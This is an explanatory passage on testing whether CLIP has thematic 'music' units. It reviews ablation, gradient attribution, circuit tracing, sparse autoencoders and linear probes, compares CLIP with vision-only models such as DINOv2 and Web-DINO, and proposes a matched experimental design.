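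### Screening thousands of units at once

Suppressing every unit separately on every photograph is slow. Dreyer and colleagues estimate the effects from the gradient instead:

$$R_k = y(x,t) - y(x,t)\big|_{z_k=0} \;\approx\; z_k\, \frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial z_k}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate of every feature's importance for an image. In a test on a large version of CLIP, removing features in order of estimated importance reduced the match between image and class name much faster than removing active features in random order. Starting with no features and adding them back in order of estimated importance also restored the match much faster than adding them back in random order.

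A simpler method compares the feature's direction with the prompt's vector and ignores the image. It can go wrong because the model's score depends on the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, and the same feature can change that angle a lot in one image and not at all in another. Suppose a photograph's vector has 3 units of length along the direction for music, which is also the direction of the prompt, and 4 units at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.6, and halving the music part lowers it to 0.35. If the vector had only the music part, halving it would leave the cosine at 1.

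The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but setting a feature to zero can be a large change, so the estimate works best for choosing which units to actually suppress. The method works at any layer in principle, but Dreyer and colleagues tested it only on the class token after the last block and did not check its accuracy for units as early as layer 10.

### When suppressing the unit changes nothing

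If the match with musical prompts stays the same, the obvious conclusion is that CLIP doesn't use the unit. But other units may carry the same information. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for any musical photograph, and a later layer computes

$$\text{music} = \min(1,\; a + b + c)$$

Suppressing any one or two of the three neurons leaves the result at 1, but suppressing all three lowers it to 0. A tester who suppresses them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

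*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) states that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little. Later layers can also partly compensate for a missing neuron by responding differently, which researchers call self-repair.

The remedy is to suppress units in groups. The tester ranks the candidates by how well they separate musical from non-musical photographs, then suppresses the best one, the best five, the best twenty and so on, comparing each group with random groups of the same size and activity. If the match falls sharply only when twenty are suppressed, CLIP uses the information, but no single music unit is responsible for the match. The tester can also raise the unit's activation on a photograph of a coffee mill, which should increase the photograph's match with musical prompts if later layers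 use the unit as evidence of music. An increase would show that the unit can influence the output, but not that it normally does.

### What single neurons contribute to CLIP's output

Gandelsman and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of self-repair by calculating a neuron's contribution along particular routes through the model. The most direct route goes from the neuron's output on the class token straight to the joint space. Earlier work had found that the contributions of feed-forward steps along this route hardly vary between images. So they calculated what they call the second-order effect, in which a later attention step picks up the neuron's output and carries it to the class token:

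$$\phi_k = \sum_{j}\sum_{p} a_{j,p}\, h_{k,p}\; M V_j\, d_k$$

Here $h_{k,p}$ is the neuron's activation at vector $p$, and $j$ runs over all attention heads in later layers. The weight $a_{j,p}$ is head $j$'s attention to that vector when it updates the class token. The matrix $V_j$ is the transformation the head applies to what it carries, and $M$ projects the result into the joint space. Since $\phi_k$ lies in the same space as the caption vectors, a tester can compare it directly with the vector for "music".

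Gandelsman and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 after replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, about the depth of the reported music unit. In layer 9, it fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let the rest of the model respond, it fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair.

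The lower figure comes from subtracting the neurons' contribution while holding everything else fixed, so it reflects how much they contributed to the original output. The higher figure reflects how CLIP behaves without them. A music unit could have a large second-order effect and still be dispensable. The model could also use a music unit whose second-order effect is small, because the calculation leaves out the unit's influence on later neurons and on where later heads direct their attention.

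Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only each neuron's largest effects and replaced the rest with the neuron's average effect, but it dropped markedly when they replaced the 100 largest. This is another reason to test a music unit on musical photographs.

A single direction in the joint space, scaled differently for each image, captured most of what mattered about each neuron's effect. Gandelsman and colleagues described these directions as combinations of word vectors. One neuron in layer 9 had "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent" among its strongest words. Snow is associated with both Advent and school closings, so this neuron's output resembles a caption topic more than a kind of object. Another neuron combined "yacht" and "motorhome" with "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top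 images included both boats and cars.

They then used such overlaps to test CLIP. They took words that important neurons linked to a wrong class, had a language model write scenes that included them, and generated pictures of those scenes showing only the right class. In the most successful of five tasks, which involved dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified about 23% of the pictures, compared with less than 1% when the words came from random neurons. In the other four tasks, it misclassified between 5% and 8%, compared with at most 1.3% for random neurons. These mixed associations therefore affect CLIP's decisions, though usually not by much. A tester could do the same with a candidate music unit. If its direction contains unrelated words, such as "waterfall", and adding waterfalls to pictures raises their match with musical prompts, CLIP is using the unit, but the unit is polysemantic.

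### Tracing abstract words through icons

Ding and colleagues combined interventions with a map of how the model gets from an image to a word. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which icons represent with test tubes. They traced 3,000 of these icons through a version of OpenCLIP.

CLIP ranked the correct word first for 74.3% of the traced icons. This figure probably overstates how well CLIP understands pictures, because every icon in two of the three equal-sized groups contained the word itself or an equivalent symbol. Fewer than 3% of the icons in the whole collection contained either.

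The tracing relies on sparse networks, called transcoders, that stand in for the feed-forward steps. Using them for all 12 steps lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, so the imitation is close. Ding and colleagues then calculated how much each feature $s$, with activation $a_s$, contributed to each later feature $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

The tracing method gives a credit of 1 to the word the icon stands for, such as "angry". It divides this credit among the features that raised the word's score, in proportion to their contributions, then divides each feature's share in the same way until it reaches the image. If a fire feature contributed 0.6 to "angry" and a face feature 0.3, they would receive two thirds and one third of the credit. Ding and colleagues call the resulting network of features a circuit. The circuits contained 162 features on average,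 and the one for "angry" included concrete anchors such as fire.

High calculated credit doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, so the researchers tested the circuits by adding random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At the second-highest of four noise levels, disturbing features that carried half of the traced flow cut the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. At the highest level, the cut was about fourfold for features carrying a tenth of the flow and about thirtyfold for features carrying nine tenths. Disturbing the same number of features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1%.

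Ding and colleagues matched the number of features and the noise level, but not how active the features were, which weakens this control. By the formula above, an inactive feature contributes nothing, so every feature in a circuit is active. About 95% of all features are inactive on a typical image, so a random selection from outside the circuit is mostly inactive. If the noise was proportional to each feature's activation, the control barely disturbed the model. A comparison with equally active features outside the circuit would show whether the particular circuit matters.

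In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues removed everything except the circuit. The score for the correct word was then no better than with a random set of features of the same size. When they restored the most active 3% of the features outside the circuit, the score returned to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. Restoring the outside features did not help when random features replaced the circuit. The circuit is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. They describe the addition as small, but the transcoders have 589,824 features. If the percentages refer to all the features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600, or most of the roughly 29,500 active on a typical image.

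Annotators judged 300 strong links and 75 mismatched controls. They found 74.6% of the real links specific to the word, compared with 22.9% of the controls. In 21.3% of the real links, the anchor named the word or a type of it. In another 45.6% it was a cue from the same situation, and in 7.7% it worked by convention or comparison, so just over half of the real links were indirect, as fire is for anger. The annotators judged 11.0% of the real links and 28.0% of the controls to be merely related, with no specific cue.

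### Whether captions explain the circuits

In one path that Ding and colleagues illustrate, features for a snowflake and the colour white lead to the word "merry". This is probably because people write "Merry Christmas" on and about wintry pictures. A caption-topic explanation predicts this kind of link.

Ding and colleagues nevertheless rejected co-occurrence in captions as an adequate explanation, because a concept's rank by credit in the circuits barely correlated with its rank by association with the word in captions. The average correlation stayed between 0.07 and 0.08 when they varied the number of images per word. Before correction for multiple tests, 14% to 27% of the correlations were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The two rankings are therefore probably related, but only weakly.

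Both measures are noisy. A language model named the concrete concepts in each icon, each feature received up to ten of these names, and each circuit is an approximation. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero according to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\, \sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of each measure's variation that are not noise. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as 0.07. To hide a true correlation of 0.5, both would have to be as low as 0.14. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to conceal a strong relation.

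The choice of concepts is a bigger problem. The concepts ranked for "angry" all come from icons of anger, so the list includes fire, frowns and red faces but mostly leaves out snowflakes. The correlation measures whether CLIP relies more on the things captions mention more, among things that already go with anger. It can't show whether captions determined which things go with anger. To test that, one could compare the caption associations of the real links with those of the mismatched controls. The lists also include colours and outlines, which get much of the credit in the circuits but are rarely mentioned in captions.

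The test also counted words only within captions, so it missed links between a picture's contents and the words in its caption, and between things that appear in the same pictures. An object detector could count how often flames appear in training images with "angry" in the caption. A stronger test would remove those image-caption pairs, retrain the model and see whether the path from fire to "angry" disappears. Until someone does this, the topic explanation remains possible for the icons and for music.

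Ding and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found in icons may not carry over to cluttered scenes. They also note that their features only approximate the model's computation, that some may be polysemantic, and that information outside a circuit can contribute to the result. They found broadly similar layers of features in DINOv2, which is trained without captions.

Their method could still show whether CLIP connects different images of music through a shared unit, which suppressing a single unit cannot show. A tester could trace the circuits for photographs of a record player, a dancer and a violinist back from the word "music". If CLIP has a unit that unites the photographs and uses it, all three circuits should pass through that unit. If the circuits are separate, the photographs have nothing in common inside the image encoder and are linked only by the caption's vector.

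## Comparing CLIP with vision models trained without text

Testing CLIP alone can't show whether vision transformers trained without language lack music units. A tester also has to search a vision-only model for them and, if the search fails, decide what that means.

### What "lacks the concept" can mean

A failed search for a music unit has three possible explanations. The model's activations may carry no information about whether an image is musical. They may carry that information spread over many units, so that a linear probe can find it even though no single unit responds to music. Or the model may have a music unit that the search missed, for example in another layer. Researchers may report any of these as the model lacking the concept, but that is true only in the first case.

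In this invented example, a model has three units. Each responds mainly to how an image looks, but its activation is 1 higher when the image is musical.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin drawing | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Hourglass drawing | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Disco ball | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Silver lamp | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Sheet music | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Crochet chart | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

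None of the three units is specific to music. Each has an AUROC for music of only 0.67, and the two images that most activate unit 1 are the violin and the hourglass. But a linear probe that adds the three activations and classifies an image as musical if the sum exceeds 13.5 is correct for every image.

A sparse autoencoder could learn a separate feature for this shared direction, but training would only weakly favor it. The direction accounts for about 2% of the variation in the table, so a feature for it would barely improve the reconstruction. A probe can therefore detect the concept in a vision-only model even when searches of its neurons and sparse features don't find it.

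Probe results can also be misleading. A linear classifier that receives 768 numbers per image can usually divide 769 images into any two groups, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. Even a probe that does well on new images may be combining features that the model keeps separate. If a model has separate directions for guitars, stages and record players, for example, the probe can add them together to recognise musical images, even though nothing in the model connects them.

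A tester can detect pooling by leaving one kind of musical image out of the training set. If the model represents what musical images share, a probe trained on violins, disco balls and their non-musical partners should also separate sheet music from crochet charts. A probe that has only learned a list of objects should do no better than chance. In the example, the probe does separate sheet music from crochet charts, provided that it leaves as wide a margin as possible between the musical and non-musical training images.

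### Brazil, accidents and lamps

Stevens and colleagues, who suppressed a sparse feature in CLIP in the blue jay experiment, also compared CLIP's features with those of DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder on layer 11 of each model, then marked patches of an image and found the features most active there, as they had for the blue jay's wing.

One CLIP feature responds to the Brazilian flag, the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the similar-looking Belgian flag. A third responds to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of a French king. These concepts are thematic, as music is, because they group different kinds of things, such as a flag and a pavement, by topic. The three features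 are consistent with the region neurons that Goh and colleagues found in a convolutional version of CLIP.

A fourth CLIP feature responds to car accidents, plane crashes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal in general.

Stevens and colleagues then searched DINOv2 for counterparts. The feature they found for Brazil responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the accident feature did not respond reliably to all the accident pictures, and its top ImageNet images did not show crashes. They report that other DINOv2 features respond to parts of the subject, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but that none responds to both the photographs and the cartoons. They conclude that captions give CLIP knowledge of the world that purely visual training cannot provide.

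The examples are good evidence that CLIP has sparse features for themes, but much weaker evidence that DINOv2 has none. This is partly because both autoencoders learned from ImageNet, which has no classes for Brazil or accidents, and this limitation may not affect the two models equally. If the direction for a theme accounts for more of the variation in CLIP's activations than in DINOv2's, CLIP's autoencoder may learn it from a few examples while DINOv2's does not. Stevens and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty by inspecting the resulting features, so they may have favored settings that produced features that look meaningful.

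The direction of the search matters more. Stevens and colleagues searched only from CLIP to DINOv2. Suppose that each model has a single feature for each of 30 themes, drawn independently at random from the same 100. A researcher who starts from CLIP's 30 themes should expect to find nine of them in DINOv2. DINOv2 would then seem to lack 70% of CLIP's themes, although the two models are equally good. Starting from DINOv2's themes would make CLIP look just as deficient.

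The comparison also covers only four of CLIP's 24,576 features, so it doesn't show how many CLIP features have a theme or how many of those have a match in DINOv2. A useful baseline would be a second autoencoder trained on CLIP from a different random start. If the Brazil feature had no counterpart there either, its absence from DINOv2 would be little evidence of a difference between the two models.

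Since they did not train probes for Brazil or accidents, their results can't show whether the information is missing or spread out. Olson and colleagues' results hint at an explanation for the difference in style. Their linear classifiers, which recognised sketches better from DINOv2's output than from CLIP's, also had to recognise other renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. Each classifier received either a model's original output vector or the activations of sparse features learned from it.

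| Test images | CLIP, original | CLIP, sparse | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 53.50% | 53.83% | 62.18% | 63.38% |
| Other renditions | 57.54% | 55.77% | 75.15% | 66.31% |

With the original vectors, the classifier for DINOv2 recognised renditions much better than the one for CLIP, so DINOv2 must carry a good deal of information about objects that holds across styles. Its sparse features lose some of this information. Using them lowered accuracy on renditions by almost nine percentage points for DINOv2, compared with less than two for CLIP. A search through sparse features could therefore underestimate how well DINOv2 links photographs with cartoons, more than it would for CLIP.

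This is only a hint, because the classes are objects and an accident is not an object. Olson and colleagues also used a large, 40-layer version of DINOv2 without matching its size to CLIP's, and their autoencoders differ from those of Stevens and colleagues.

### Whether a woodwind feature counts against the claim

Olson and colleagues found DINOv2's features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments by measuring coverage, the share of the classes under a feature's WordNet heading that activate it. They computed this for features from all 40 layers and compared the results with two baselines:

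| Units | Number examined | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Sparse features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

About one sparse feature in a thousand covers a heading almost completely, roughly 80 times as many as chance produced. A feature that responds to only one class automatically gets a coverage score of 1, and it's unclear whether the published totals exclude such features. But the effect doesn't depend on them, because in layer 36 alone, 90 features that responded to more than one class had full coverage.

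A single stray response can also greatly lower a feature's score on this measure. A woodwind feature that also responded to electric fans would have a coverage of nearly zero, because only a very broad heading contains both. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this, and the true number of features for categories may be higher than the number in their table.

These features are evidence against the wider version of the music claim, which covers all vision-only models and not just label-trained classifiers. DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels (though labels influenced which images were chosen), yet some of its features respond to whole categories.

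These features may not count against the claim about themes, because a model could form the categories by detecting shared parts. Woodwinds are mostly tubes with holes or keys, whales resemble one another, and so do warships. The woodwind feature therefore shows that a model can learn without captions to group things that look somewhat alike, but not whether it needs captions to group things that look different.

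A tester could use the same method to test themes by replacing the WordNet headings with thematic ones. For example, the tester could write a definition of music and use it to group ImageNet's classes for instruments, loudspeakers, microphones and stages under one heading, then count the features that cover this heading in DINOv2 and in CLIP. Olson and colleagues report coverage only for DINOv2. The evidence for themes in CLIP so far consists of selected examples, which can't be compared with counts of categories in DINOv2.

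### Predicting abstract words without a text encoder

Ding and colleagues, who traced CLIP's circuits from icons to abstract words, also traced circuits in DINOv2. In CLIP, they started from the match between the icon and the word's text vector. DINOv2 has no text vectors, so they tried two ways of constructing a target for each word.

For the first, they took the icons labelled with a word, leaving aside the ones they wanted to trace, and averaged DINOv2's vectors for them. If $v(x)$ is the vector of icon $x$ and $D_c$ is the set of icons for word $c$, the target and the score of a new icon are

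$$\bar{v}_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} v(x), \qquad s_c(x) = \cos\big(v(x), \bar{v}_c\big)$$

The word whose average icon is most similar to the new one counts as DINOv2's prediction. The second target is the sum of what the features most strongly associated with the word contribute to the new icon's own representation. The score is again the cosine between the icon's vector and the target.

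With either target, the mix of features in DINOv2's circuits changed from layer to layer much as it did in CLIP's. The clearest difference was in icons that contained writing, where CLIP often switched to text features on the way to the word and DINOv2 did so much less. Ding and colleagues had expected this, because nothing in DINOv2's training rewards connecting written words with their meanings.

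The similarity between the circuits is weaker evidence about concepts than it sounds. The labels on the icons supply the abstract words, so the average-icon method is a kind of probe, and it can succeed by pooling. Suppose that three kinds of musical icon have vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so that DINOv2 sees nothing in common between them. The cosine between each kind and their average is still

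$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

which could easily be higher than its cosine with the average for any other word. DINOv2 would appear to recognise all three as music. A fourth kind, at right angles to the others and missing from the average, would score 0. Leaving out whole kinds of icon would therefore be as useful here as it is with linear probes.

The second target has a different problem. It consists partly of the icon's own features, so it will tend to resemble the icon somewhat whichever word it stands for.

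Ding and colleagues report CLIP's accuracy at choosing the right word and the effect of disturbing its circuits, but their appendix on DINOv2 includes neither result. The sparse networks used for the tracing imitated DINOv2's feed-forward steps better than CLIP's, accounting for 98.0% of the variation in their outputs compared with 92.2%, so poor imitation is unlikely to be hiding differences between the models. But without accuracy figures for DINOv2, readers can't tell whether similar circuits lead to equally good recognition.

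### Testing whether captions make the difference

Even if a better search confirmed that CLIP has a music unit and DINOv2 has none, captions would be only one possible reason, because the two models also learned from different images and with different losses. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, an earlier model trained on captions. ConVIRT and two similar models had trained for days on 100,000 to 200,000 images, and one of the main changes in CLIP was to use far more. Comparing CLIP with the newer and larger DINOv3 would not solve the problem, because those models also learned from different images.

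In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to isolate the effect of captions by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, a vision-only method with nearly the same loss. SimCLR learns to match two altered copies of one image, while CLIP learns to match an image with its caption. The researchers trained both from scratch using the same images, convolutional image encoder and random alterations. Some differences remained; for example, SimCLR compared each image with twice as many false matches.

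They then froze each model and trained linear probes for 12 image classification tasks. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Conceptual Captions, 200,000 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 |

Captions helped when there were enough of them and they described the image well. COCO's captions were written by paid annotators who were told to describe the important parts of each image. YFCC's captions are titles that Flickr users gave their own photographs, and they often don't mention what the photographs show. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the titles of 100,000 YFCC images with computer-generated descriptions, CLIP's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. Adding more images hardly improved SimCLR, so CLIP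 still outperformed it when there were enough good captions.

The probes tested categories such as cars, flowers and textures, and the best captions for those may not be the best for a theme. Captions made only of object names worked surprisingly well in these tests. When the names were complete and consistent, accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 57.5% for one human caption per image and 61.3% for a random choice among five human captions. Researchers could test whether models trained on lists of objects develop thematic units at all. If CLIP learns about music from captions that name the topic, such lists should be much less effective.

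How the captions are prepared could also matter. Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, so that "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". This puts a phrase about music into captions that would otherwise contain only a singer's name, and might lead a model to group singers together.

### Two billion images, with and without captions

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on two billion image-caption pairs from MetaCLIP, a collection assembled for training CLIP models, and trained DINOv2 on the images alone. They used vision transformers with one to seven billion parameters. They call the vision-only models Web-DINO.

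Fan and colleagues tested the models by connecting each frozen image encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, through a small adapter. They trained the adapter and the language model to answer questions about images, and averaged the scores on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the results for encoders with two billion parameters. Web-DINO appears three times because they also trained it on only the images that contained text, and on only those that showed charts, tables or documents. Every model processed two billion images in total, so the smaller sets were repeated.

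| Model and training images | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Visual detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO, all | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO, with text (50.3%) | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents (1.3%) | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |

When both models were trained on the same images, CLIP's whole advantage came from questions about text and charts. On the other three groups of questions, CLIP averaged 58.7 and Web-DINO 58.8. Web-DINO improved steadily with size, from 49.0 at one billion parameters to 53.9 at seven billion, whereas CLIP largely stopped improving after three billion. Web-DINO had the higher average from five billion parameters up.

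These results make it risky to treat the public version of DINOv2 as typical of models trained without captions. It averaged 47.9, even though it processed larger versions of the images than Web-DINO did. The largest Web-DINO averaged 55.2 after processing eight billion images during training. Neither model used captions, so the difference of about seven points must come from other factors, such as the training images, the amount of training and the size of the model. If DINOv2 lacks a feature for Brazil, these factors could also be the reason. The training method matters too. Fan and colleagues found that masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, did better than Web-DINO on questions about text but worse on the others.

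A model that never received a caption did better than CLIP on charts and documents after training on pictures of them, so its features must preserve the shapes of letters well enough for a language model to read the text. Masking the words in concert photographs is therefore a sensible precaution with vision-only models as well as with CLIP.

These results don't show whether Web-DINO has a music unit, because the adapter and the language model can combine information from many units, and they learned to do so from text. Like a linear probe, the test shows that information is available somewhere in the image encoder's output. It also has no separate score for themes, so a model could do well without connecting a disco ball with a record player.

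Fan and colleagues measured something closer to shared meaning by comparing how Web-DINO arranged images from Wikipedia with how Llama models arranged the captions, without training either model on the other. Agreement was higher for Web-DINO than for the public DINOv2, increased slightly with model size, and increased most with further training. Vision-only models therefore come to organise images more like language models organise captions, which makes it more plausible that some of them group images by theme. The comparison did not include CLIP, so it doesn't show how far they are from matching CLIP's agreement with language models.

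Language also had some influence on the Web-DINO models. Captions may have affected which images were included in the MetaCLIP dataset, and a model trained on text and images identified the ones containing writing.

### How to make the comparison fair

A fair test of the music claim would combine the matched training of Fan and colleagues with a search for individual units that respond to music. The model trained with text and the one trained without it should have the same architecture and size, and should process the same images the same number of times during training. Few testers can afford to train encoders with billions of parameters, but more could afford to train on a few hundred thousand images, as Santurkar and colleagues did. A cheaper option is to compare existing models whose training data came from the same source, such as Web-DINO and MetaCLIP's CLIP models, and to report the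 remaining differences in size and training.

A third model, trained on the same images but with captions that list the objects and omit words for topics, would help identify the cause. If the model with full captions has a music unit and this one doesn't, the words for topics are probably responsible. If both have one, naming the objects is enough to produce it.

The search itself should treat the models alike:

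1. Write down the definition of the theme, the test images and the score that counts as success before examining any model.
2. Train the autoencoders on the same varied images, with the same number of features and the same average number active. Choose their settings by reconstruction error, and not by how meaningful the features look.
3. Search every layer of both models, choose candidates with one half of the test images, and score them on the other half.
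4. Look for a counterpart in the vision-only model for each thematic unit in CLIP, and a counterpart in CLIP for each thematic unit in the vision-only model. Repeat the search between two autoencoders trained on the same model, to find out how often a match fails for no interesting reason.
5. Train linear probes on both models and test them on kinds of image that they have not seen, so that a missing unit can be told apart from missing information.

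People who judge whether a unit's images share a theme should not know which model the unit came from.

Music alone can't show that captions generally produce thematic units, so the tester should include many themes, such as weddings, illness or Brazil. Suppose that there are 100. Both models have a unit for 20 of them, only CLIP has one for another 20, only the vision-only model has one for 5, and neither does for 55. CLIP then has units for 40 themes and the vision-only model for 25. If $b$ is the number of themes found only in CLIP, $c$ the number found only in the other model and $n$ the total, the difference and its standard error are

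$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.15, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.048$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. CLIP would have more thematic units in this example, but the vision-only model would also have many.

This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of themes. Another training run of the same model might produce different units, as different versions of CLIP do. For a claim about one theme, the relevant sample size is the number of training runs. If three CLIP models all had a music unit and three matched vision-only models had none, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 20. With five of each, it would be 1 in 252.
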